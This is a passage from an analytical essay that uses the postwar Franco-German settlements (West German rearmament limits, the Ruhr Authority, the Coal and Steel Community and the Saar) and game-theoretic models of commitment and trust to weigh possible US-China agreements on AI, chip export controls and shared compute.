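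The WEU's Agency for the Control of Armaments could demand free access to factories and depots, and it inspected them at irregular intervals. It checked finished weapons and listed components but not production processes, and it was not allowed to inspect civilian goods. NATO officers inspected the forces under NATO command. The agency did very little about atomic weapons, which mattered most. In 1968 a Foreign Office minister told Parliament that the agency did not "at present engage in control activities in respect of atomic weapons" (Hansard, 1968). By then Euratom, the European Community's nuclear body, was inspecting civil nuclear material in West Germany.

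It is hard to know how much the limits restrained West Germany. It took about ten years to raise its 12 divisions, so the ceiling had no effect for most of that time. It never built a nuclear weapon, but its reliance on American ones may also explain that. The WEU gradually relaxed the other bans and dropped the last limits on conventional weapons in the 1980s. In 1990, with unification about to make it larger, Germany accepted a new ceiling of 370,000 troops and renounced possessing nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, in addition to making them.

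The limits had a more visible effect in Paris. At the end of December 1954, the National Assembly narrowly approved the new agreements, four months after rejecting the EDC, which would have put German soldiers in a European army. These agreements allowed West Germany its own army, but they capped its size, kept British troops on the continent, and left the French army under French control.

### The commitment problem

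Unlike the trust model, the commitment problem can explain why France wanted legal limits on a Germany that had no army and relied on American protection. The problem arises when one side will later be strong enough to break its promises.

James Fearon described the commitment problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fighting destroys lives and resources, so two sides should normally be able to find a settlement that both prefer to war. One reason they sometimes fail is that a declining side may expect its rival to demand far more later, and the rival has no way to bind itself against doing so. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell showed that large and rapid shifts in power make this dangerous. If a side stands to lose more by waiting than peace would save, nothing its rival can give it today makes up the difference.

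Suppose that two sides compete over something worth 100 in each of two periods, and that a confrontation costs each of them 20. If the side now ahead confronts its rival today, it has a 0.8 chance of winning both periods. If it waits, it would have only a 0.3 chance of winning the second. Confronting now is worth

0.8 × 200 − 20 = 140.

If it waits, the most its rival can give up in the first period is the whole 100. In the second period the rival need only offer what the other side could get by fighting, which is 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10. Waiting is therefore worth at most

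100 + (30 − 20) = 110.

So the side ahead confronts its rival, even if the rival offers it everything in the first period. The rival would also promise it 40 in the second period, which would raise the value of waiting to 140. But by then the side that was ahead is the weaker one, and the rival can offer it 10 instead, because it will do no better by fighting. A rule that guarantees the weaker side at least 40 removes the reason to confront.

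| | Side now ahead | Rising side | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confrontation now | 140 | 20 | 160 |
| Waiting without a rule | 110 at most | 90 | 200 |
| Waiting with 40 guaranteed | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The rising side would prefer the middle row, but can't have it because the side ahead won't wait on those terms. The rising side must therefore choose between 20 and 60. It gains from limits on its own power, so accepting them need not be humiliating.

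The rule must also hold in the second period, when the rising side is strong. A confrontation would then be worth 0.7 × 100 − 20 = 50 to the rising side, less than the 60 it gets under the rule, so it would not fight to overturn the other side's guarantee of 40, or any guarantee up to 50. This only works if the rule stays in place unless somebody fights. A bare promise doesn't meet that condition, because the rising side can stop keeping it and wait for the other side to react. A ceiling that can't be changed without the other side's consent comes closer to meeting it, and foreign troops in the country come closer still.

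Slowing the shift would also work. If the side ahead expected its chance of winning to fall only to 0.6, waiting would be worth 100 + (60 − 20) = 140, even without a guarantee.

France in 1950 can be read as the side ahead, though French ministers made no such calculation. "Confrontation" would have meant obstruction rather than war. France would have refused to end the occupation or to allow any German forces, which would have caused a quarrel with Washington and London and weakened the defence against the Soviet Union. Waiting would have meant letting West Germany recover and hoping for the best. The cap on German divisions slowed the shift in power, and the requirement for unanimity kept the cap in force until France agreed to lift it. By accepting limits, West Germany got its sovereignty and a place in NATO years before it could otherwise have expected them. The controls on the Ruhr's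 coal and steel raised the same problem in industry.

The weak point in this reading is that France could not have confronted Germany alone. Its earlier attempt to keep Germany weak had failed because the Americans and British would not support it. If obstruction was worth much less to France than the model assumes, France would have had to let West Germany recover with or without a guarantee, and the limits would have mattered mainly because they won votes in the Assembly. The private remarks that Creswell and Trachtenberg collected support this interpretation, since they suggest that leading ministers feared Germany less than the deputies and the public did.

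### Where the gap between American and Chinese AI stands

A bargain like this depends on both sides knowing who is ahead and which way power is moving, as France and West Germany did. In late 2026, most estimates put American AI models four to nine months ahead of Chinese ones, but those estimates have changed considerably within the year.

The longest series comes from the research group Epoch AI, whose index combines many tests. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, examined the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, Chris McGuire took the model as evidence that the American lead was holding and that export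 controls on chips were working.

On 16 July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. It beat the best American models in one set of coding tests, which Axios reported under the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, ranked it third in the world. A week later, it looked much weaker in a joint British and American evaluation, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. In 41 attempts at exploiting software flaws, it never gained full control of the target, the most serious outcome. The best American models did so 20 times on average.

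In early October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state-run China Daily, put the performance gap between US and Chinese models at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. At the end of that month, Artificial Analysis replaced its tests with harder ones, many of them unpublished. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the ranking, points out that its top ten contained no Chinese model by early December. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had been fourth under the old tests, was twelfth with 47 points, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) said that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

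Some of this movement comes from the method. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that companies release models weeks or months apart, so a Chinese model rarely matches an American one exactly. The answer therefore depends on whether it is compared with the next American model above or below it. Fitting trend lines to both countries' results is steadier but slow to register a sudden jump. Open models have a separate, narrower gap, which the British institute estimated at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

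Both the direction and the size of the shift are unclear. Chinese developers spent two years catching up, partly through efficient engineering and partly, 祁 thinks, by training on the outputs of American models. American companies are now trying to block such training. They also use their own best models for AI research, and 祁 cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, probably mostly for this reason. If stronger models help build still stronger ones, a lead could grow by itself.

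The United States is ahead in AI and has reason to worry if China is catching up. But if AI research speeds itself up, the American lead could grow, and China would have less to gain by waiting. Each government could believe that it is the one losing ground, and then both would have a reason to act early. France and Germany never faced this problem, because nobody in 1950 thought that French power would grow faster than German power.

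### What would the two sides limit?

The negotiators of 1954 could count or measure what they were limiting. They set limits in divisions and tons, and both sides could tell a 300-ton submarine from a 400-ton one. They also listed guns by calibre and defined nuclear fuel partly by an enrichment level of 2.1 percent.

No similar measure has support in AI. A limit on compute would be the closest to counting divisions, but it might not limit ability, since 祁 describes how Chinese companies came near the frontier with far fewer chips. A limit on test scores would depend on the test. A change to one index moved a Kimi model from fourth to twelfth place, though the model was the same. Kimi K3 also ranked third in the world on a general measure but fell well short on the cyber tests that might matter most for a safety agreement.

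The separation between weapons and civilian goods, which the WEU agency relied on, also does not carry over easily to AI. A model that finds software flaws for a bank can find them for an attacker. A limit on what companies release would not cover models they keep for internal use, including those that do AI research.

The former US diplomat Jay Kimmel adds that the US and Chinese governments may mean different things by the same terms. Xi has called for AI that is "secure and controllable", which can mean protecting users or protecting Chinese technology from foreign threats. Kimmel compares this with a 2015 agreement in which both governments promised not to support the theft of business secrets "with the intent" of helping their companies. Neither trusted the other to judge intent, and the agreement did not last.

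The speed of AI development makes all of this harder. The EDC took almost four years from Pleven's speech to its defeat, and West Germany had no army throughout. Even the Paris Agreements, which went through quickly, took more than six months to come into force, about as long as the average gap between the leading American and Chinese models. A ceiling on AI negotiated at the same pace might apply to systems that both sides had already surpassed.

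### Negotiating from ahead and from behind

Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reports that Bessent doubts the US-China talks on AI would happen if China were ahead. On this view, Beijing is willing to talk because it is behind, and the United States can then spread its own standards to the rest of the world.

Kimmel thinks the lead may have the opposite effect on any agreement that goes beyond talk. China appears to be racing for parity in nuclear weapons rather than negotiating limits while it is behind, and Kimmel considers this a better guide to AI than the arms treaties that optimists cite. Some of those optimists propose that both countries declare their compute and pause the training of new models by 2029, but Beijing may see this as a covert way to contain its rise. Kimmel also asked seven former US officials who had negotiated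 with China to rate 12 topics for a dialogue. They gave only nuclear risk and using AI to repair flaws in open-source software a better than even chance of progress, and neither topic would limit anyone's AI. Six people from unofficial dialogues were more hopeful than the former officials about nearly every topic. The sample is tiny and came largely from Kimmel's own contacts.

Bessent and Kimmel can both be right. A country that is behind has reason to talk, since it may learn something and delay new restrictions. But it also has reason to refuse any agreement that would keep it behind.

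One reply to both is that a country gives up least by offering limits while it is ahead. In the worked example, the side ahead can bargain for 40 or more in the second period if it does so while it can still threaten to confront, but it gets only 10 if it waits until the second period. Similarly, a country seven months ahead can take three months for extra safety tests and still be first, while a country that is level would fall behind by doing the same. But nobody can say with confidence whether the gap is nearer four months or nine, so the leader does not know how long it can delay without losing its lead.

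The reply also doesn't explain why Beijing would accept. The Paris Agreements suggest a way to make an offer more attractive. West Germany started with no divisions and a ceiling of 12, so it could grow for years before reaching the limit. Washington could likewise propose a ceiling above what either country has built. The United States would reach it first and have to stop, which would give China time to catch up. But the United States would eventually have to give up its lead, which Bessent's remarks rule out for now.

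The other way is to offer relief from something worse. West Germany accepted limits in return for an end to the occupation, whose controls were much tighter. The nearest equivalent is the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and Washington has already shown some flexibility on these. As Trump met Xi in May, Reuters reported that the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy one of Nvidia's best chips. But trading chips for limits would speed up the shift in power that the limits are supposed to make safe. The Allies took a similar risk when they gave West Germany its sovereignty, but they still had their armies there in case it went wrong.

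## Putting coal and steel under a joint authority

Any new German army would need steel, and steelmakers needed coal. The Ruhr valley in West Germany produced more of both than anywhere else in western Europe. The Allies at first controlled the Ruhr from outside. France then proposed to replace those controls with an authority that could give orders to French companies as well as German ones.

### Controls on Germany alone

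In 1946 the Allies limited steel production in all of Germany to 5.8 million tons a year. A year later Britain and the United States allowed 10.7 million tons in their zones alone. The two governments wanted western Germany to pay its own way and to export more coal and machinery to the rest of Europe, according to Time's *The Road Back*. West Germany's limit was later set at 11.1 million tons, though by 1951 its mills could have made about 14 million.

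In February 1947 France proposed an international body to run the Ruhr's industries and share out their output. The Americans agreed to a regulatory authority in March 1948, on condition that it helped the Marshall Plan. On other questions, the Americans and British often acted without France. According to CVCE's *The International Authority for the Ruhr*, they put a German administration in charge of the mines in November 1947, and a year later issued their own law on reorganising the Ruhr's companies.

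Six governments signed the agreement for the International Authority for the Ruhr in London on 28 April 1949. The Authority's main task was to divide the region's coal, coke and steel between German use and export. Under CVCE's *Agreement for an International Authority for the Ruhr* (1949), the Authority set a minimum export share, so foreign steelmakers could count on German fuel. It could also order Germany to end prices or freight rates that kept foreign buyers out, and it could question witnesses and inspect records and plants. If a German government failed to comply, the six signatories could declare it in default and recommend measures against it, although no one could do the same to them.

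France did not control the Authority either. The United States, Britain, France and Germany had three votes each, and Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had one each. Most decisions required eight of the 15 votes. At first a British officer represented Germany, so the American, British and German votes together could outvote the rest by nine to six.

The Authority had little money and depended on the occupying powers to carry out its decisions, but Germans still resented it. Many thought France was using it to exploit the Ruhr while the Allies dismantled competing German factories. Under *The Petersberg Agreement*, West Germany joined the Authority in November 1949 and the Allies largely stopped the dismantling. The opposition Social Democrats called Adenauer the "Chancellor of the Allies" for accepting. Six months before Schuman's announcement, Adenauer was already asking to extend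 the Authority to the French, Belgian and Luxembourg coal and steel districts, so that the same rules would apply to those countries and Germany.

### Why France agreed to bind itself

In September 1949 the Western Allies asked France to propose a settlement for German coal and steel in time for a conference in London on 10 May 1950. The economist Eline Poelmans writes in *Changes in the Structure of Coal and Steel Industries under the ECSC* that Monnet thought the Americans would probably raise or abolish the ceiling on German steel production if France arrived without a proposal, and that French steelmakers might lose the Ruhr coal they needed to expand. Monnet and his colleagues wrote nine drafts of a proposal between 17 April and 6 May, all of which are in CVCE's *The Schuman Declaration*. Schuman announced the plan on 9 May, the day before the conference.

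France's difficulty was that its controls were strong but unlikely to last. Suppose a control is worth v to France in each year that it survives, and has a chance s of surviving from one year to the next. Its expected total value is

v(1 + s + s² + …) = v / (1 − s).

If a one-sided control is worth 10 a year to France and has a 70% chance of surviving each year, its expected total value is about 33. A joint rule also binds France, so it might be worth only 4 a year. But if Germany has its own reasons to keep the rule, and the yearly chance of survival is 95%, the total is 80. The joint rule is the better choice as long as its yearly chance of survival is above 88%. These numbers are only illustrative, but France had already seen one-sided controls loosen when its allies almost doubled the ceiling on German steel output in a year, even though the new ceiling covered a smaller area.

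West Germany gained equal treatment and a way out from under the Ruhr Authority. Under the full text in the European Union's *Schuman Declaration May 1950*, the new High Authority was to respect the Ruhr Authority's powers for as long as they remained in force. But Schuman promised Adenauer that the Ruhr Authority would be abolished by the time the common market was working. It closed in May 1952, shortly before the ECSC opened.

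In return, France exposed its steel companies to tariff-free competition from stronger German companies and put them under the same inspectors and fines.

### How the Coal and Steel Community worked

The six governments signed the treaty on 18 April 1951. The *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (CVCE, 1951) gave the High Authority nine members with six-year terms. The governments chose eight by agreement, and those eight elected the ninth. No country could have more than two members, so the French and German members voting together still needed a fifth vote for a majority. Members could not take instructions from any government. They could not hold an interest in coal or steel during their term or for three years afterwards.

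The High Authority could issue decisions, which bound governments or companies in every detail, and recommendations, which set a goal but left the method to them. It could also give opinions, which bound nobody. Its powers were broad, but most came with a limit:

| Subject | What the High Authority could do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Tax coal and steel production | 1% of average value, unless two-thirds of the Council agreed to more |
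| Information | Demand data from companies, check it, and fine those that lied or refused | It had to keep business secrets and could owe damages if it did not |
| Prices | Make companies publish prices, ban discrimination by nationality, and set maximum prices | It had to consult the Council and a committee of producers, workers and consumers |
| Investment | Make companies submit their plans, and publish an opinion on them | It could stop outside funding only for plans that relied on subsidies or other forbidden help |
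| Cartels | Fine companies that fixed prices, limited output or divided markets | It had to allow joint selling that improved efficiency without controlling the market |
| Mergers | Approve them in advance, and break up illegal ones | An appeal to the Court suspended a break-up |
| Falling demand | Impose production quotas | It needed the Council's consent |
| Shortage | Divide supplies among the member countries | It could act alone only if the Council failed to agree unanimously on a plan |

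The tax gave the High Authority an income that no single government could cut off. The power to demand information was just as important, because the High Authority could not police prices or mergers without knowing what companies were doing. A company that refused or lied faced a fine of up to 1% of its annual turnover, and up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it withheld the information. The treaty combined this power with a duty of secrecy and a right to damages because companies were giving commercial secrets to a body partly staffed by their competitors' countrymen.

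The rules on cartels and mergers were aimed mainly at the Ruhr, where the biggest companies owned everything from coal mines to steel mills. Engelsberg Ideas' *America's role in the creation of Europe's postwar prosperity* credits the American lawyer Robert Bowie with a crucial part in dealing with these companies' power.

Monnet had wanted a strong High Authority with fairly weak bodies around it, but in the negotiations the Dutch in particular insisted on a Council with one minister from each government. Where the treaty required the Council's consent, a proposal normally needed four of the six votes, including one from a country that produced at least a fifth of the Community's coal and steel by value. Only France and West Germany produced that much, so they could block a proposal together but not alone. If the Council split three to three, they could also pass a proposal together, provided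 that the High Authority insisted on it. France and West Germany had equal weight in the Council, whereas a British officer had represented Germany in the Ruhr Authority.

An Assembly of 78 members, normally chosen by the national parliaments, could dismiss the whole High Authority by a two-thirds vote on its annual report, but had no say over individual decisions. A Court of seven judges heard appeals from governments and directly from companies, which had a month to appeal. The judges could overturn a decision that broke the treaty, but they could not question the High Authority's economic judgement unless it had abused its powers or plainly misread the rules.

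### Did pooling make war impossible?

The treaty left the mines and mills with their owners and in their own countries, so it fell short of the promise in Schuman's declaration that the pool would make war between France and Germany "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". If a West German government had seized the Ruhr's steelworks to make guns, the High Authority could have fined the companies, but it would have needed German officials to collect the money.

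The 1949 agreement left the occupying powers in control of coal and steel supplies to any German industry they had banned on security grounds, and provided for an international body to take over that power later. The 1951 treaty contained nothing similar. It required the institutions to encourage companies to expand, which fits poorly with Poelmans's description of the ECSC's main aim as preventing West German coal and steel from regaining their pre-war strength. By 1960 West German mills, including those of the Saar, made about three times as much steel as the old ceiling had allowed.

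A weaker but more plausible claim is that a German government would have found it harder to prepare for war in secret, because companies had to report their output and investment plans to an authority with French members. This advantage shrank after 1955, when West Germany began to rearm with French consent. Steel going to arms factories was then no longer a sign of bad faith, and the limits on German weapons mattered more than the data on steel.

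Commercial ties alone had not kept the peace. French and German steelmakers had divided up markets in a cartel from 1926, but Germany still invaded France in 1940. The declaration promised that the new organisation would expand production, whereas cartels restrict it.

### The coal crisis

Historians have a low opinion of the ECSC's economic results. John Gillingham, in *Coal, Steel, and the Rebirth of Europe, 1945–1955*, calls the ECSC the "success of a failure". The pool did not work as Monnet had planned, partly because he was unwilling to compromise as its first president, but the settlement between France and Germany lasted. Companies and governments regularly ignored the common rules. Each coal-producing country exported very little of its coal. From the mid-1950s, the High Authority approved mergers that put some of the Ruhr's steel companies back together.

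Milward, whose account of French motives stressed the need for German coal, also doubted that the pool had made the industries much more efficient. His book *The European Rescue of the Nation-State* (1992) shows how payments from German and Dutch coal producers helped keep Belgium's unprofitable mines open. The payments made poor economic sense, but it was remarkable for Germany to support a neighbour it had invaded in 1940.

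The High Authority faced a serious test in 1958, when European mines struggled to sell their coal. Imported coal, much of it American, was often cheaper than European coal even after shipping. Oil was replacing coal, and steelmakers needed less coal for each ton of steel. Mining companies piled up unsold coal, then cut working hours, and finally began to close pits. In the spring of 1959 the High Authority asked the Council to let it declare a "manifest crisis" and impose production quotas. The Council refused in May, with both France and West Germany opposed. Quotas would have let the High Authority decide how much each country's mines had to cut back, at a time when closures threatened unemployment and strikes. At the end of the year the High Authority let Belgium, where the trouble was worst, restrict coal from the other member countries, so a national market replaced the common one there.

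The treaty was written when coal was scarce, and it was better suited to a shortage than to a glut. The High Authority could divide up scarce supplies itself if the ministers failed to agree, but it needed their consent to impose quotas when there was too much coal.

### Control, or the habit of joint rule?

The refusal of 1959 is good evidence that French security did not depend on controlling German coal by then. If it had, France should have welcomed the chance to give a common authority power over the Ruhr's output, but it voted against doing so. The refusal didn't damage relations between France and Germany, which signed the Élysée Treaty less than four years later.

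Control had mattered more at the start. In 1950 French ministers were about to lose the ceiling on German steel and needed something in return. The promise of German coal on the same terms German buyers got met that need, whether or not the High Authority later enforced it well. In the trust model, the pool mainly raised R, the value of cooperating, because it gave France secure supplies and freed West Germany from the ceiling. It also helped with the commitment problem, because a stronger Germany would find it harder to cut off French steelmakers without breaking a treaty with five countries.

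The evidence that joint rule became a habit is more indirect. When the same six countries set up a wider common market in 1958, they copied the ECSC's executive, council, assembly and court, and so kept the places where governments met and settled disputes. But they gave the new executive, which was supposed to control the governments, less independent power and gave the ministers more. The High Authority merged into the European Commission in 1967.

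This suggests that most of the lasting benefit came from joint rule, which the promise of control helped to start. But the same years also brought fast economic growth and continued American protection, so it is hard to tell how much difference the ECSC made.

### Is compute the new coal?

Coal and steel were unusually easy to pool. Officials could count them in tons. Nobody could move a coal seam, and few companies would move a steelworks. French steelmakers also needed German coal and coke, so both countries had something to gain from a common market. Compute shares some of these properties:

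| | Coal and steel in 1950 | AI chips and data centres in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Tons of output | Number and type of chips, but not the ability of the models they produce |
| Location | Mines fixed, mills nearly so | Buildings fixed, chips easy to move, users anywhere |
| Mutual need | France needed Ruhr coal, and West Germany needed Allied consent to expand | China wants American chips, but the United States does not need Chinese ones |
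| Working life | Decades | A few years |

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) uses Epoch AI data to estimate that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI compute in October 2025, China 15% and the European Union 5%. The United States had computing power equivalent to about 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, China 231,000, and the other G7 countries together 79,000. These are outside estimates, and a pool would need declarations and inspections.

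The comparison with coal weakens because companies can use computing power in another country remotely. A French steelmaker had to bring coal from the Ruhr by rail or barge, where officials could see it, whereas a Chinese company can train a model in a Malaysian data centre by moving only data. A pool that covered only chips in China and the United States would miss such training, and one that covered rented compute would need help from many other governments.

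The bigger difference is that the need would not be mutual. American companies design most of the best AI chips, so Washington would be sharing its supply with a rival whose chips it doesn't need. China does refine most of the world's rare earths, which electronics manufacturers need, and a deal that traded secure supplies of those for chips would be closer to the Franco-German one. But neither side would learn much about the other's AI from a trade deal.

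Even coal did not remain a shared necessity for long. According to Poelmans, the share of the ECSC's steel made in an area including the Ruhr, the Saar, Lorraine and parts of Belgium fell from 91% in 1952 to 73% in 1967, because companies had built new plants near the coast, where they could use imported coal and ore. The ECSC had about 15 years to build other ties while dependence on shared coal steadily declined. Chips can fall behind the frontier in two or three years, so a compute pool would have to keep buying new ones to stay relevant.

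### Proposals to build AI together

Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership for "bridge powers", countries with enough researchers, data and compute to contribute to frontier AI but not enough to keep up alone. Charles Martinet of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative led the drafting, and the 29 authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

They argue that several countries can share the cost of training a model because that cost is the same whether the model has five million users or 500 million. They project that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of a leading computing cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. Members would contribute money, compute, data or staff, and receive licences to use the resulting models. Researchers would work together at a few central sites, while some of the computing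 could take place elsewhere. Europe already plans five large data centres with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027.

The paper also argues that the talent is available, since 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This overstates the number a partnership could hire, because it includes people born elsewhere who have settled in California and would have to leave some of the best-paid jobs in the world.

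The partnership would exclude the United States and China, the two leaders in AI, and much of its purpose is to make other countries less dependent on them, so it isn't a way for those two to build trust. The ECSC mattered because it included the two countries most likely to fight each other. A partnership of countries that already get on would be more like the European laboratory CERN or the aircraft manufacturer Airbus, both of which the blueprint cites as precedents.

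The partnership could still affect the rivalry. The paper predicts that its members would have more say over global rules, and that competition for researchers would push other developers towards more responsible methods. But it also calls for the partnership to reach the frontier and perhaps move ahead of it. That would add another competitor, and the leaders might respond by going faster.

A more immediate weakness, which the blueprint acknowledges in its notes, is that the partnership's computing power would in practice come from American chips. Its members would depend on another country for an input, roughly as the French steel industry did in 1949, but without a Ruhr Authority to guarantee them a minimum supply.

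A 2023 proposal by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis is more inclusive. Their Multinational AGI Consortium would have the sole right to develop the most advanced AI, and its member governments would stop everyone else from doing so. If the United States and China joined, it would bring the rivals into one institution, as the ECSC did, but it would require far more of them. The ECSC left companies in business and competing with each other. A country that cheated gained at most some unfair sales, whereas one that secretly kept its own AI programme after everyone else had stopped might gain a decisive lead. In the trust model, T would be high and S very low, so each side would need to be almost certain that the other would comply before it joined.

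### Chip controls and the Ruhr

The two governments are currently restricting access to AI technology rather than pooling it, though Washington has not done so consistently. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China by replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications. In May, guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that exporters still needed licences to supply companies headquartered in China, including those operating abroad.

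On 16 November, three days before Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its export rules for advanced chips. Exporters now need a licence to send them to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk that someone will divert them to China. Foreign data centres that supply a lot of compute to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence or face restrictions. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) lists exemptions for systems used by online retailers and social media companies, and for American companies' data centres in the five countries. According to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), the stated purpose is to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips, and exporters must investigate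 who owns or controls their customers.

China had published its own draft a month earlier, on 16 October. It would control exports of 23 AI technologies, though companies could still sell access to their models through websites and apps. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that the draft excludes anything already public through open-source releases or academic papers. According to the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the strictest rules would ban exports of the core technology behind models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. Exports of certain advanced chip designs would need permission. The commerce ministry said one reason for the controls was to prevent misuse, including of systems that can write and alter malicious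 software by themselves.

The American rules resemble the early controls on Germany in some ways. A stronger country is trying to limit a rival's use of an industry that matters for both wealth and weapons, and it has to keep revising the limits. The closest parallel is the steel ceiling, which was also meant to limit what the other side could produce.

The Ruhr Authority is a poor parallel for American chip controls on China. It made Germany share its coal with other countries, while the chip controls keep American technology away from China. It gave Germany three votes and, from 1949, a delegate at its meetings, but China has no say in American export rules. The occupying powers could send inspectors into any German steelworks, whereas American officials have to work through exporters and data centres in other countries. The controls on the Ruhr restricted only Germany, while the United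 States and China are each restricting what the other can get.

The main question is whether Washington might one day exchange its controls for joint rules, as France did. It could offer China relief, but the timing would matter. Suppose the controls cost China one point whenever they are in force, and start from the usual payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0. With no deal, P falls to 1. If China has to keep its side of a bargain before the controls end, a broken American promise would leave it exploited and still under controls, so S falls to −1. The threshold is then

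(1 + 1) / ((4 − 3) + (1 + 1)) = 2/3,

which is the same as without any controls. If relief comes at the start, S stays at 0 and the threshold falls to a half. So the controls give Washington something to trade only if it pays early, and it can't easily recover chips that it has already delivered.

France traded its controls for joint rules because its allies were likely to remove the controls anyway. Nobody can overrule Washington in the same way, though smuggling, rented compute and Chinese-made chips may weaken its controls. AsiaOne's November article reports that billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips had already reached data centres used by Chinese AI companies. If American officials expected the controls to stop working within a few years, they would have the same reason as France to prefer joint rules. But this reasoning assumes that every year matters equally. Officials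 who believe that the next two years will decide the AI race would choose the stronger control now, even if they expected to lose it soon afterwards.

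## The Saar settlement and concessions as evidence of intent

The Saar was the hardest territorial dispute between France and West Germany after the war. The region had coal mines and steelworks, and nearly all of its million or so people spoke German. France had run the mines after the First World War, but in 1935 nine out of ten voters chose to rejoin Germany, which Hitler then ruled. French troops took charge of the Saar again in July 1945. France and West Germany argued about it for the next decade and settled the matter four years after the ECSC began work.

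### How France gave up the Saar

In 1946 France separated the Saar from the rest of occupied Germany and set up customs controls between the two. By the spring of 1948 the region used French money and belonged to a customs union with France. It had its own constitution, parliament and prime minister, Johannes Hoffmann, but he governed under a French high commissioner. Parties that wanted the Saar to rejoin Germany could not stand in elections, and in December 1952, 24% of voters cast blank ballots in support of them.

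While Adenauer was negotiating a supranational solution for the Saar, The Spectator's *The Saar* (1954) recalled that he had called the region a perfect case for one. The plan was to place the Saar under Western European Union and leave its economy tied to France. Two days before the signing, after meeting German party leaders, Adenauer refused to call the arrangement a "statute" and asked for a more temporary-sounding word. He also wanted elections to the Saar's parliament instead of a referendum. The American ambassador in Paris, Dillon (1954), heard this from the French. Adenauer nevertheless signed a statute on 23 October 1954, with a referendum to follow in 1955.

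The statute was one of the Paris Agreements. British officials, in papers collected in *Das Saarland zwischen Frankreich, Deutschland und Europa*, called the agreements a "packet" in which Germany conceded the statute and France conceded German sovereignty. But the French concession was unconditional, while the German one depended on the referendum. If the Saarlanders voted no, the French would probably claim, without legal grounds, that the Germans had tricked them.

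The pro-German parties were free to campaign in 1955. CVCE's *The Saar referendum (23 October 1955)* includes a cartoon from one party's newspaper showing the statute as a trap about to close. Hoffmann's party and the Saar's Social Democrats supported the statute. So did Adenauer, but the Saar's own Christian Democrats decided in August to oppose it. On 23 October, voters rejected the statute by 423,434 votes to 201,973, a majority of 68%, on a turnout of about 97%.

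The ballot had not asked whether the Saar should join West Germany, and British lawyers agreed with the French that a "no" vote restored the earlier position, with France in control. The next day René Massigli, a senior French diplomat, told the British ambassador that his government intended for Hoffmann to resign, a caretaker government to hold elections in December, and Paris and Bonn to publish friendly telegrams to "lower the temperature", according to *Das Saarland zwischen Frankreich, Deutschland und Europa*. Massigli still hoped that a new Saar government would negotiate a European substitute for the statute, so France's initial calm did not mean it had agreed to leave.

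That hope did not last. The historian Rainer Hudemann told The Local that Saarlanders treated the result as a vote for Germany and that the French government accepted this interpretation. CVCE's *The Saar question* describes a note on what France wanted economically, which the French foreign minister, Antoine Pinay, gave his German counterpart, Heinrich von Brentano, on 12 December. The December election confirmed the shift towards the pro-German parties.

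The two governments agreed on terms in June 1956. France would get 90 million tons of coal over 25 years from the Warndt, the Saar's richest field, and would keep economic rights in the region until 1960, though these would shrink over time, Time reported. West Germany would also help pay to turn the Moselle into a canal, which would make freight cheaper for French steelmakers in Lorraine. The Ruhr's industrialists opposed the canal. Brentano told the German parliament that it might be a fair price for better relations with France, according to *Saar Agreement* (1956) in The Press, a New Zealand newspaper.

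Brentano and the new French foreign minister, Christian Pineau, signed the treaty in Luxembourg on 27 October 1956. It also amended the ECSC treaty, as CVCE's *The Treaty of Luxembourg (1956)* notes. The French upper house approved the accords on 26 December, and six days later the Saar became a West German state. The customs border moved to the French side of the region in July 1959.

### When a concession is evidence

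A concession says something about intentions only if a side that meant to cheat would be less likely to make it. Suppose that a government thinks there is a 0.4 chance that its rival is trustworthy. A trustworthy rival would make a certain concession with probability 0.8, and an exploiter would make it with probability 0.2. If the government sees the concession, its trust rises to

(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.32 / 0.44 ≈ 0.73.

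With the starting payoffs used earlier, cooperation is worthwhile when trust is above two-thirds, so this one concession is enough to justify it. If the rival refuses to make the concession, trust falls to 0.08/0.56, or about 0.14.

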